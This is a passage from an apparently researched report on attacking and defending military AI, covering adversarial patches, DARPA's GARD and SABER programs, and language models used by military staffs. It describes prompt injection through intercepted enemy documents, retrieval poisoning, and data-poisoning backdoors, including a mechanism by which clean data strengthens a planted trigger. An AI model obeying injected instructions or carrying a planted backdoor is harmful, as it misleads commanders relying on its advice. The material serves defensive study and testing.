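where c sets how much weight to give to avoiding the alarm. Against voting models, the attacker adds up the scores of all of them. If the software blurs each picture by a random amount, the attacker averages the gradient over many random blurs. Researchers call these adaptive attacks, and they have broken most of the defenses they were aimed at.

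In 2017 Carlini and Wagner evaded ten published detection methods. A later team found that seven of the nine defenses accepted at a leading 2018 conference worked only by making the gradient useless to the attacker. Inputs that fooled the models still existed, and the team found them in other ways. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented 13 newer defenses, whose inventors had already tried to test them against adaptive attacks. No single method worked on all 13, so a developer cannot rule out such attacks by running a standard test program. Adaptive attacks can sometimes be designed quickly. *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (2020) describes one that partially broke a published detector within two and a half hours of a first look at its code.

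These attackers usually had the defense's full code, which an enemy may lack. Military secrecy therefore provides some protection, but perhaps not for long, because a drone that crashes behind enemy lines may have both the recognizer and its detector on board.

RAND tested two defenses that rely on secrecy, and neither worked well. The first trained three models, each on a third of the data, and kept two in reserve in case the enemy stole the one in use. Each model scored only 10 to 12 percent against an attacker with no inside knowledge, compared with 18 percent for one model trained on all the data. The second shuffled the pixels in a secret order, which weakened the attacks but cut the model's accuracy on ordinary images by 20 percent. Checking the picture against a different type of sensor avoids this loss of accuracy, since a printed pattern does not fool a radar.

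### A Jeep, a drone and a printed patch

To see whether patches work outside the laboratory, Zhang and colleagues drove a Jeep through brush and high desert while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet. They computed the patches with full knowledge of the three detection models they used, which is the best case for an attacker. Patches added digitally to the images cut detection rates to nearly zero. Printed patches on the Jeep also confused the models at low altitude. At 100 feet, for example, the models recognized the Jeep as two separate objects. Above about 100 feet the patches stopped working, because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern.

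Zhang and colleagues conclude that attacks designed to hide objects are less dangerous to the US military than academic research implies. They estimate that a patch might need to be the size of a football field to work at realistic surveillance distances. They add that even a patch that worked in 99 percent of video frames would let the model identify a moving vehicle once every 3.3 seconds.

The altitude result is good evidence, since the patches failed even though the attacker had perfect knowledge. The 3.3-second estimate is weaker because it treats successive video frames as independent, when a patch that fools the model in one frame will probably fool it in the next. The 100-foot limit also applies to only one camera, and a longer lens would resolve the pattern from farther away. Attack drones that use machine vision come much closer than 100 feet. At 20 meters per second, a drone covers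 the last 100 feet in a second and a half, which may be enough time for a patch to spoil its aim.

The same report also covers radar. An attacker can use corner reflectors, which are cheap metal shapes that return a very bright echo. In simulation, putting one on each vehicle cut a recognition model's score for finding and naming vehicles from 57 to 32 percent. Retraining the model on images with reflectors brought the score back up to 56 percent. Reflectors are also a poor way to hide a vehicle, because the bright echo attracts attention.

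A simple change to recorded speech can impair recognition more than a sophisticated one. A model identified Mandarin speakers correctly 82 percent of the time. A carefully computed alteration, inaudible to people, reduced this to 70 percent, while lowering the sampling rate by a tenth reduced it to 32 percent. The computed alteration was at a slight disadvantage because it was designed to fool a transcription model, not this one. But when the researchers sent the clips over a real radio, both the altered and unaltered ones arrived too noisy for transcription software.

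RAND's experiments covered only attacks that hide something, not patterns that make a model detect a launcher where there is none. Such patterns could waste an opponent's time and ammunition, much as decoys do. The report also assumes that defenders can recover quickly, since retraining a model against a known attack is often easy. Defenders first have to notice the attack, which depends partly on luck and on how often people check the model's work. The new model then has to reach the units that use it, which can take many hours over a slow link.

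### From GARD to SABER

DARPA's first large effort in this field was Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD). DARPA (2019) introduced it with the example of an altered stop sign that a self-driving car's model classified as a 45 mph speed limit sign. Existing defenses worked only against particular attacks, and GARD aimed to find defenses that worked against broad categories of attack.

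GARD's most lasting products are probably its test tools. DARPA (2021) described Armory, a testbed that runs defenses against known attacks in repeatable scenarios, and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that Armory uses. DARPA's *GARD* page also lists APRICOT, a dataset for studying how well physical patches work against object detectors, and a collection of deliberately typical defenses for researchers to practice attacking. GARD was due to wind down in fiscal year 2024, and DARPA passed some of its tools to the Pentagon's AI office. Turek said the program had built state-of-the-art defenses, which may well be true, but the ImageNet results above show that even the best defenses are still far from reliable.

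GARD's successor in this area, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), studies attacks instead of defenses. It aims to build a red team that can attack military AI under realistic conditions. According to DARPA's *SABER* page, nobody has demonstrated these attacks in operational settings, so the risks remain largely unknown. The program's solicitation, DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), treats laboratory success rates as an upper bound, because researchers typically had direct access to the model and complete control of its input.

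SABER has two nine-month exercises, each with four experiments of about a week. In the first, the red team tries to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle as it crosses rough terrain. The vehicle is likely to have cameras, thermal sensors, satellite navigation, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and radar. It may come from RACER, an off-road program whose final experiment DARPA held at Fort Irwin. A prospective bidder assumed this in a question, and DARPA did not correct it in its answer. In the second exercise, the red team tries to make a small helicopter-type drone fail its reconnaissance or strike missions. The drone will probably have only optical and thermal sensors.

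The red team may combine printed patterns, cyberattacks and electronic warfare, as long as they affect the vehicle through its AI. It may break into the vehicle to change its camera model's input, but not to take over the steering directly. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, program manager Nathaniel Bastian says earlier work focused too much on the model and neglected the sensors, data links and training pipeline around it. The solicitation does not promise the red team passwords or model weights in advance. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) adds that the exercises will compare several levels of access, from full knowledge of the model to almost none. That comparison could help show how far RAND's table of attacker knowledge applies to real equipment.

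DARPA scores the red team with the formula

effectiveness = 1 / (θP × P + θT × T + θC × C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of the attack, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the three weights add up to 1. Suppose the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the attack slows the vehicle from 10 to 6 meters per second, and T and C are both 0.4. The effectiveness is then 1/0.5, or 2.0. DARPA wants each exercise to end 40 percent above its baseline, which here means 2.8. The red team could reach that by slowing the vehicle to about 3 meters per second. It could also raise the score to 2.5 by halving T and C, without slowing the vehicle further. A published score would therefore show how vulnerable the vehicle is only if P, T and C were reported with it.

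DARPA expected to start the program in early November 2025. On that schedule, the ground exercise would have run from March to November 2026, and the drone exercise would follow until August 2027. The work may be running later, since the US software company Kitware (2026) did not announce its two-year contract of about $4 million for physical-world attacks and field tests until May. DARPA does not appear to have published any results by early December 2026. Participants need DARPA's approval to publish, and they do part of the work in secret, so this lack of results is not evidence that the attacks failed.

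## Language models that advise commanders

Military staffs now use language models, which generate text by predicting it one piece at a time, to summarize reports, search intelligence and draft plans. These models can be easier to mislead than image recognizers, because an enemy may only have to write something they will process, rather than change what a camera records.

### What staffs use them for

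In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform that offers commercial language models for office work and other unclassified tasks (War Department, 2025). By September 2026, 1.7 million of the Pentagon's 3 million personnel had used it, about half a million of them almost every day, according to *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026). The total is uncertain because *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) quotes a higher figure from another official that same week.

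Language models are also moving onto secret networks. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, whose AI is to help combine data and support decisions there. The Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for fusing intelligence and speeding up targeting, is one classified system that uses such models. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reports that it had over 100,000 users by September 2026, twice as many as in January, and that a Pentagon official said it helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the campaign against Iran. Maven at the time included Anthropic's Claude, which the military used to speed up target analysis, write other intelligence products and simulate battles, according to the Brennan Center, a US policy institute. After a contract dispute, the Pentagon moved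 Maven to other models. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, lists ChatGPT and Grok among the models Maven's users have tried.

Other systems draft courses of action, the alternative plans from which a commander chooses. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) describes Thunderforge, a prototype that uses language models to draft operation plans and orders and then runs them through simulated war games. The Pentagon intended it first for its Indo-Pacific and European commands. In an Air Force experiment called DASH 3, AI tools, which may not have been language models, produced courses of action in under a minute, while people took about 19 minutes. The U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that 97 percent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48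 percent of the human plans. These percentages compare the best tool with typical human performance. AI in the service's tests also hallucinated, presenting false content as fact, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*.

Probasco writes that Russia, China and Israel, like the United States, are adopting AI decision support, and that Iran has reportedly used commercial AI models to find and target US bases.

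### From an intercepted document to a recommendation

Suppose a brigade intercepts a two-page enemy supply message. According to the message, an artillery battalion will move to the north bank of a river on Thursday and need 40 tonnes of shells there. Software translates the message and cuts it into passages of a few hundred words. A small model then converts each passage into a list of numbers, producing similar lists for passages about similar things.

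An intelligence officer asks where the enemy will put its artillery this week. The software converts the question into a list of numbers, as it did the passages, and looks for the passages whose lists point in the most similar direction. With lists of only two numbers, the question might be (0.8, 0.6), the intercept (0.6, 0.8) and a report about rations (−0.6, 0.8). Multiplying matching numbers and adding the results gives the intercept a similarity of 0.96 and the ration report a similarity of 0. Real lists contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the software compares them in the same way. The similarity measures whether a passage is on the topic, not whether it is true.

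The software combines the best few passages, the officer's question and the developer's standing instructions into one text. The language model continues that text with an answer, for example that the enemy's artillery is moving north and the brigade should shift its reserve to meet it. If developers have given the model tools, it can also update the map or draft the order. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes a Palantir product with several of these parts, including software that analyzes intercepted communications and an interface for questions in plain language.

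The intercept can mislead the brigade in three ways. The model may repeat false claims from it as fact, follow an instruction in it, or react to a word in it that triggers a backdoor, a hidden behavior that someone planted by poisoning the model's training data. Even without enemy interference, a model can also invent a battalion that no document mentions. The War Department says that retrieval and web search "dramatically" reduce this risk on GenAI.mil. Some reduction is reasonable to expect, since the model can copy facts from documents instead of guessing them, but its answers then depend on whoever wrote those documents.

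### Instructions hidden in the text

Prompt injection works because a language model receives the developer's instructions, the officer's question and the enemy's message as a single stream of text, with nothing physically separating orders from evidence. If the intercept includes an instruction for AI models to leave the north bank out of their summaries, the model may follow it. The enemy can put the instruction where a person is unlikely to see it, such as in a file's hidden fields. The enemy doesn't need to break into the brigade's network, because the brigade itself brings the document in.

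Developers try to prevent this by training models to rank their sources of instruction. The developer's instructions come first, then the user's, and text from documents has no authority. Developers give the model many documents that contain conflicting commands and reward it for treating those commands as information. This makes the model less likely to follow commands in the intercept, but because the behavior is learned, it isn't guaranteed.

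Published tests show large improvements in resistance to hidden instructions. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that such instructions succeeded in 23.6 percent of its tests on a version of Claude that operated a web browser, and in 11.2 percent after the company added safeguards. The tests covered 123 cases from 29 attack scenarios. That November it reported a rate of about 1 percent for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, which had stronger safeguards and faced an attacker that adapted to them. The two tests differed, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

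An attacker who can try repeatedly succeeds more often than these rates suggest. In a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, a single attempt against Opus 4.5 succeeded about 5 percent of the time, but at least one of ten attempts succeeded about a third of the time. An enemy who expects a brigade to collect its radio traffic can send hundreds of messages. Published defenses have also done badly once attackers study them. In October 2025 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 recent defenses against prompt injection and related tricks. The original papers for most of these defenses had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12. Defenses for image recognizers had failed in the same way five years earlier.

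Newer models may resist more attacks, but results for a browser assistant are weak evidence of how well a military planning system would resist them. Park, Shim and Kim (2026) note in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* that public evaluations of complete systems of this kind remain limited, largely because of secrecy.

### Separating reading from acting

A more dependable defense is to accept that some injections will work and limit what they can do. The model that reads the intercept has no tools and can only fill in a form with a unit type from a fixed list, a grid reference and a date. A second program, which never receives the original text, uses the form to update the map. An instruction to delete the target list cannot reach the second program because the form has no field that could hold it.

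Debenedetti and colleagues built a general version of this design, called CaMeL, in 2025. One model turns the user's request into a short program before any untrusted data arrives. A second model, which has no tools, extracts values from documents, and ordinary software runs the program. That software labels every value with its origin and checks a set of rules before each action. A rule might forbid sending a document to any address that came from an intercept. CaMeL completed 77 percent of a standard set of office tasks with its security guarantee in force, while an unprotected system completed 84 percent.

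Losing seven percentage points seems acceptable for sending orders or changing a target list. The design suits intelligence work less well, because an analyst often learns from one document what to look for in the next, and a program written in advance cannot account for that. The design also protects actions better than judgment. If the reading model writes a free-text summary for the commander, an injection can still make it omit the north bank without breaking any software rule, and the commander then holds back the reserve.

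The more access a model has, the more harm an injection can do. An official complained to Vincent that GenAI.mil could not work inside an email inbox, which made it far less productive than the commercial tools the official used at home. But this restriction also keeps a malicious email from reaching the model unless somebody pastes it in. Such limits may not last. According to Harper, the Pentagon's workforce had already used the platform to create 100,000 agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks.

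### Planted documents and the origin of claims

An enemy can also plant false documents for the search step to find, an attack called retrieval poisoning. Because the search ranks passages by topic, a passage written to match a question that officers are likely to ask will rank near the top. In PoisonedRAG, a 2025 security conference paper, Zou, Geng and colleagues added five planted passages per question to a collection of about 2.7 million, and Google's PaLM 2 model gave the attacker's chosen answer 97 percent of the time. The software normally retrieved only five passages, so planted text could fill every place. When it retrieved 50, planted text made up at most a tenth of the passages the model read, but the attack still succeeded 41 percent of the time.

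PaLM 2 dates from 2023, and a newer model might detect the contradictions more often. But reading more passages is a weak defense if the model counts five copies of one claim as independent evidence. A better method is to have the model answer from each source separately and then compare the answers. Like taking the median of several sensors, this works only if most of the sources are trustworthy.

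Software can group passages by source only if it has a record of where each one came from. The identifiers that prevent double counting of images can do the same for text. Every sentence of a recommendation would carry the number of the passage it is based on, and a separate check would test whether the passage supports the sentence. In the example, the officer would see that the claim about the north bank rests on one intercept. If a claim has no supporting passage, the model probably made it up.

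This matters more for language models than for recognizers. *From Reliability to Fit*, published by the US Army War College, points out that operators can in principle check whether a recognizer named a vehicle correctly and retrain it if it did not. When a model describes the current situation, trust has to rest on things like the origin and quality of its data. A proposed plan is even harder to check, because nobody can observe how the rejected alternatives would have turned out.

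### Backdoors that clean data can strengthen

The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* warns that training on contaminated terrain data could make US intelligence models misread features of a battlefield. A backdoor is harder to notice than a general loss of accuracy, because the model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, which could be an ordinary word such as the name of a unit.

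In 2025, Souly and colleagues found that only about 250 poisoned training documents could plant a backdoor in language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, even though the largest had trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, which is probably easier to teach than a subtle bias in military advice.

Adding clean training data can strengthen the effect of poisoned data, though developers had generally expected it to weaken that effect or leave it unchanged. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) reported this in *Homeopathic Learning*. They told a model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in response to prompts from a user called Michael. A fresh copy of the model trained on these lists never answered ordinary questions in German. When they added 100,000 clean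 lists for other users and trained again, the model answered in German 72 percent of the time if the question mentioned Michael, and never on the control questions.

| Behavior when the trigger is present | Trained on poison alone | Trained on poison and clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in German (Qwen3-8B) | 0% | 72.0% |
| Answers in German (Gemma-3-4b-it) | 0% | 98.7% |
| Answers like a 19th-century person (Qwen3-8B) | 8.1% | 71.9% |
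| Gives harmful or hostile answers (Qwen3-8B) | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Mislabels marked digits as 7 (small image model) | 9.8% | 60.5% |

Longer training does not explain the result. Training on the poisoned lists alone for as many steps produced no German, and using 20 times as many poisoned lists produced at most 4 percent.

Clarke and colleagues offer an explanation based on simple regression. In the poisoned data, the number task and the name Michael always appear together, so the data don't show which of them should trigger German. In a toy version, the task is three times as strong a signal as the name, so the score for German is 3 × task weight + name weight. The poisoned examples require a score of 1. Training favors small weights, and the pair that gives this score with the smallest sum of squares is 0.3 for the task and 0.1 for the name. A question that mentions Michael but is unrelated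 to numbers then scores only 0.1. Adding clean examples that show the same task without German pushes the task weight toward 0 and the name weight toward 1, so the name alone then produces a score near 1.

An inspector who tested only the 5,000 lists would have passed them, because none contained a word of German and a model trained on them alone showed nothing unusual. If a contractor supplied an army with such examples and the army mixed them with its own clean examples in the same format, the army itself could activate the backdoor. The army therefore needs to test the final model as well as each dataset, though testers who do not know the trigger may still miss the backdoor.

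The experiments used small models and additional training on narrow tasks, so they do not show how often this would happen in the much larger models that the Pentagon buys. The number lists also work only if the poisoner starts from the same base model as the victim. The 19th-century persona does not have this requirement, because the poison was archaic bird names from a book. One Gemma model learned to answer in German from 100,000 training examples that were all poisoned, so poisoning does not always require clean data.

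### Scanning models for backdoors

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started a program called TrojAI in 2019 to detect backdoors in trained models. Research teams submitted scanning software to the US standards institute NIST, which tested it on models, roughly half of which contained a planted backdoor. The software had to estimate the probability that each model contained one. Some scanners search for a small change to the input that pushes many different inputs toward the same wrong answer. Others look for statistical traces in the model's weights.

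A good score in such a test can mislead a buyer, because backdoors are presumably much rarer in practice than in the test. Suppose a scanner catches 90 percent of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5 percent of clean ones. If half of all models have a backdoor, about 95 percent of the flagged models will have one. If only one model in 100 has a backdoor, about 15 percent of the flagged models will. The scanner would still be useful for choosing which models to examine more closely.

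Language models are especially hard to scan for hidden triggers. A vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces allows 10^15 triggers of just three pieces, and trying a million a second would take about 32 years. The harmful behavior can also vary, from wrong coordinates to a slightly more optimistic tone, so the people running the scan may not know what to look for. Most scanners also need the model's weights, which companies usually keep secret for their best models, so an army would have to write access to them into the contract. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* recommends purchasing standards for reliability and for how well staff can monitor such systems, and research to make them more secure.

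### A false report with nothing hidden in it

On the night of January 5, 2025, in a command post at Pokrovsk, Ukraine, Édouard Maurin's first mission was to make a fake radio call. Maurin (2026) writes in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* that the people there knew Russian forces were listening. Such a call only has to resemble a real one and needs no instruction to a machine.

If a listening army fed a call like that to a language model, the call, like a decoy, would get past the defenses described so far. The model could ignore every hidden instruction and still summarize the false report accurately. A system that separates reading from acting would still pass on a false grid reference in the correct format. The origin label would correctly identify an enemy radio as the source, and a backdoor scanner would have no backdoor to find.

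The error then carries over into the plan. Park and colleagues explain that planners begin by predicting what the enemy is likely to do, so maneuver plans based on a wrong prediction may fail. In the river example, a model could produce an excellent plan for defending the north bank while the attack comes from the south. Graders who saw only the plan might call it viable and tactically valid, so a score like the 97 percent in DASH 3 does not measure resistance to deception.

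Confirmation from a source that the enemy would have to fool separately helps protect against deception. Drone footage of 40 tonnes of shells arriving on the north bank adds a lot because such a delivery is hard to fake, while a second intercept from the same radio network adds little. The software could require support from two different types of sensor before marking a claim as confirmed. A second language model does guard against faults peculiar to the first, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told Vincent that relying on a single model had been a mistake. But a second model is no substitute for independent confirmation, because two models given the same false intercept will probably agree.

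### AI-made deception and its detection

Writing many consistent false documents used to take a team of skilled linguists. A language model can now write two hundred messages between invented supply officers, with matching names, dates and quantities, in minutes. In August 2026 Adm. Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, warned that simple AI tools were undermining leaders' confidence in digital information. According to Tucker, Bradley's own staff had played pranks with fakes that outsiders probably could not have recognized. Bradley also expected AI agents to attack the datasets commanders rely on, and said the government was working to protect that data. A US counterintelligence official said that AI had "made deception scalable" and that every source would become increasingly suspect.

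These judgments come from experienced officials, who did not say how many deceptions had succeeded. The judgments deserve weight mainly because the capability they describe is easy to observe. If the officials are right about suspicion, AI-made fakes can also help an enemy without fooling anyone, as cheap decoys do.

Bradley also saw benefits. He said shared intelligence and close coordination had made possible the rescue of a downed F-15 pilot behind enemy lines in April, and that new tools for combining sources could help people reach the truth faster. An intelligence official told Tucker that operators now draw on dozens or even thousands of data sources, updated every 15 minutes. No analyst could compare an intercept with all of them, but a language model can help. It might find that the artillery battalion supposedly heading north was at a repair depot in the south the day before. An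 enemy can make a false report fit what it knows the brigade knows, but would find it much harder to make the report fit observations it doesn't know the brigade has made.

The evidence for this kind of checking is still mostly official testimony and plausible reasoning. Tools that look for signs of forgery in recordings or pictures have been tested more publicly, with discouraging results. Chandra and colleagues (2025) collected fakes that circulated online in 2024 and found that open-source detectors scored 45 to 50 percent lower on them than on older test sets. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts. These detectors learn the flaws of existing forgeries, which newer generators may not produce. They also cannot detect a false statement that a real person reads into a real radio, as in Maurin's call.

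Human review remains necessary, but Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026) found little evidence that the Pentagon monitors how AI affects its users' judgment. Automated checks also take computing power. Harper reports that the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said in September 2026 that the department doesn't have enough. A staff could save computing power by checking only the claims that would change the recommendation if they were false. In the river example, the staff would send a drone to the north bank before moving the reserve, and leave the other details of the intercept for later.

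## Failing safely, and testing under attack

An enemy with enough jammers, time and decoys can get past any of the defenses described so far. Designers therefore have to decide which functions of a decision system should shut down first, which should keep running and how the system should recover. An army can find out whether those choices were sound only by attacking the system in a test.

### Losing capability in steps

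Designers start from the essential minimum, the least the system must still do for the unit to carry out its task. For the drone and its battery, that might be getting a correct hundred-byte target report to the guns within a minute. Above this minimum, designers define fallback modes that need progressively less to run. One possible set looks like this:

| Mode | What still works | What it needs |
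|---|---|---|
| Full | Video, fusion of all sensors, AI recommendations | 1 Mbit/s and a distant data center |
| Reduced | Text reports, local map, local AI recognizer | 10 kbit/s and the unit's own computer |
| Minimum | Target reports and fire orders, checked by people | 300 bit/s, shared keys and a paper map |

A fallback mode is useful only if it does not depend on whatever has failed. If soldiers still have to log in through a cloud server to send a text report, the fallback mode fails along with the cloud. Engineers can find such dependencies by switching off each shared component in turn and trying to send a report.

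If a system takes 20 seconds to change modes and an enemy turns a jammer on or off every 30 seconds, a system that reacts immediately spends two-thirds of its time changing modes. Designers can avoid this by letting the system drop to a lower mode quickly but return only after the link has worked for, say, ten minutes. An enemy may also jam a secure link to push the unit onto a less secure one, so even the minimum mode has to authenticate its messages.

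Isolating a damaged part keeps the damage from spreading. In fiscal year 2018, one red team's break-in at a US command allowed a separate red team to attack another command, because the commands' networks trusted each other. DOT&E's *Cybersecurity*, the test office's review of that year, recommends dividing networks into separate enclaves and removing connections that missions do not need. It also recommends tools that automate backups, isolation and restoration. Cutting off an infected server also stops everything that depends on it, so commanders need to know in advance what they would lose.

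To recover an isolated computer, staff reinstall signed software, replace the keys it held and load data from a backup made before the intrusion. If the intruder got in ten days ago and the unit keeps backups for only seven, every backup may contain false data. Before reconnecting the computer, staff can test it with a report whose correct response they already know. Guidance from DTE&A, the Pentagon's office for developmental testing, calls for systems to recover from the loss of critical functions and for staff to be able to deal with faults both during and after a mission.

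An AI model can fail safely by declining to answer. Suppose a recognizer labels 85 of 100 pictures correctly. If it declines the 20 with the lowest confidence scores and gets 76 of the other 80 right, its accuracy on the pictures it labels rises to 95 percent. An analyst who needs 30 seconds for each declined picture then has ten minutes of extra work. Smoke or an unfamiliar vehicle could make the model decline many more, so staff need a rule for pictures nobody has time to check, such as marking them "unidentified" on the map instead of dropping them. Declining gives little protection against a good decoy, because the model labels the decoy with high confidence.

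### Scoring a system over time

Engineers often measure resilience as average performance over a period, with normal performance counted as 1:

resilience = (sum of performance in each hour) / (number of hours)

A system that is down for 6 of 24 hours and works normally for the rest scores 18/24, or 0.75. One that keeps 60 percent of normal performance during those six hours scores (18 + 6 × 0.6)/24, or 0.90.

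The average is misleading if the task needs at least 70 percent. Both systems then fail for the same six hours, so the higher score doesn't help the battery. A third system that runs at 75 percent all day also scores 0.75 but never fails.

Testers should therefore report how much of the time the system stays above the required level and how long its longest interruption lasts. The average is the same for 72 five-minute gaps as for one six-hour gap, but a target report that stays valid for twenty minutes can outlast a five-minute gap and would probably expire during a six-hour one. Testers must also count only correct results as performance, because counting every delivered message would give a perfect score to a battery that promptly received orders to fire at decoys.

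### When to act on an uncertain report

Let p be the probability that a target is real, F the cost of a false action and M the cost of a missed one. Firing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and holding fire has an expected cost of p × M. Firing is the cheaper choice when

p > F / (F + M)

If a false action does 9 units of harm and a missed one does 1, the threshold for acting is 0.90. The earlier decoy calculation gave an 84 percent probability that the suspected launcher with ruts beside it was real, which is below the threshold, so the battery holds fire while somebody checks. Firing immediately would do 0.16 × 9, or 1.44, units of harm on average, while holding fire would do 0.84. A check that always gave the right answer in time would be worth up to 0.84 units, because it would remove all of that expected harm. If the launcher threatens a crowded headquarters and the harm from missing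 it rises to 3, the threshold falls to 0.75 and the battery should fire.

The threshold depends only on how many times worse a wrong strike is than a missed launcher. If a commander considers one wrong strike as bad as nine missed launchers, the threshold is 90 percent. But the rule works only if the probability is accurate. If software counts the report of ruts twice and displays 96 percent, the battery fires when it should have waited. Some sites, such as hospitals, also need protection that does not depend on this calculation.

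### Human review under pressure

Armies often rely on a person to reject wrong recommendations, but experiments show that people frequently accept them. In 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid missed an event, students using it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students with no aid. When the aid gave advice that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65 percent of the time.

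Targeting officers have more training than those students, and experience seems to help. Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 people in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from an AI or a human analyst. People with a little knowledge of AI were the most likely to trust it too much, and this tendency leveled off among those who knew more.

People tend to follow an automated aid more often when they have to work fast (Rice and Keller, 2009). This can improve results if the aid is more accurate than a hurried person, but it makes them worse if an enemy has deceived the aid.

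In March 2003, a US Patriot air defense battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. The system had classified the jet as a missile and received no valid identification signal from it, and the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit, so the crew had less contact with units that might have corrected the mistake. British investigators noted that Patriot crews trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied Patriot afterwards, also criticized unquestioning trust in its automation and called for deeper training.

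Crews of the US Navy's Aegis air defense ships help set the rules under which the system may fire by itself. This should teach them where the rules go wrong, but crews can also be wrong when the machine is right. In 1988 the Aegis cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's computers had correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing, but some of the crew reported that it was descending. Training therefore has to include cases where overruling the machine is a mistake.

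Evidence on Chinese training is thinner. The decoy exercise at Zhurihe exposed Blue's officers to errors by an AI-assisted targeting system, but in the published account they learned of the errors only when the controllers stopped the exercise. In 2025, PLA authors were still complaining that officers rely too heavily on automation.

Some changes to the review can help. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that making people think before they saw or accepted an AI's advice, for example by deciding for themselves first, reduced overreliance more than showing them explanations did. Participants liked these methods least, and deciding first takes time that a battery's crew may not have. An army could also plant false recommendations in drills and count how many each reviewer catches, as airport security does with images of weapons.

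Another option is to stop asking a person to approve every step. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) argues that as machines become more autonomous, people should command them as they command subordinates, by stating the purpose and the limits. This suits a unit that has lost contact or has only seconds to act. But the paper presents a concept, illustrated with an invented scenario, and a badly chosen limit could cause the same mistake many times before anyone notices.

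### Survivability figures for fiscal year 2025

DOT&E rates systems on whether they accomplish their missions (effectiveness), whether troops can operate and maintain them (suitability), and whether they withstand attack (survivability). DOT&E compares its results for fiscal year 2025 with those of the previous nine years:

| Rating | Fiscal year 2025 | Fiscal years 2016–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | 4 of 11 (36%) | 89 of 167 (53%) |
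| Suitable | 3 of 13 (23%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |
| Survivable | 6 of 12 (50%) | 40 of 132 (30%) |

Of the six systems that did not pass on survivability, four failed and two passed in part, mainly because of weaknesses to cyberattack.

The rise from 30 to 50 percent does not prove that US systems have become harder to disable. If the true rate had stayed at 30 percent, six or more of 12 systems would still pass about 12 percent of the time by chance. Treating the rise as a trend would also mean accepting that effectiveness and suitability collapsed in the same year. The samples are also not random, because they depend on which programs reach a test and a report. A year with many simple vehicles could score better than a year with many networked systems, even if engineering had not changed.

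The tests also had gaps. Ten of DOT&E's 28 system reports lacked enough data for a full assessment. DOT&E graded the testing in 26 evaluations and found it adequate in 16, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four. It did not have enough data to judge how resilient the architecture that US Cyber Command uses to run its operations would be under cyberattack.

Cyber weaknesses may also be the leading cause of failure partly because testers look for them most. DOT&E reports that its tests covered cyber threats more often than threats in the electromagnetic spectrum, such as jamming. If testers did not jam a system, it may be rated "survivable" even though its radio links are vulnerable to jamming.

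Comparisons with later years will be harder still. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to DOT&E. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the office's civilian posts fell from 126, 106 of them filled, to 30. Hegseth said the cuts removed redundant functions and would save $300 million a year. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes streamlined some processes, but also that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs, with gaps in electronic warfare among other fields.

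DOT&E also oversees fewer programs than before. The number fell from 265 to 173, according to the Office of Senator Warren (2026). Breaking Defense reports that 173 was the number before 90 programs were removed, but DOT&E's own count on September 30, 2025, after the order, was 173, which better fits the senator's account. Oversight is particularly thin for programs on a fast-track route to fielding. Only 15 of roughly 110 were on DOT&E's oversight list in February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). DOT&E staff told GAO they worried that the services could use this route to avoid some tests.

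### The jammers and ranges testers lack

Even a fully staffed test office would lack much of the equipment it needs to imitate a capable enemy. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources* calls for more and different emitters to imitate enemy radars, GPS jammers and data-link jammers. It also calls for mobile receivers that record every signal during a test. Without these recordings, analysts may not be able to tell whether a link failed because of jamming or an ordinary fault. For testing against air defenses, the paper calls for movable copies of enemy vehicles with realistic coatings, camouflage and decoys.

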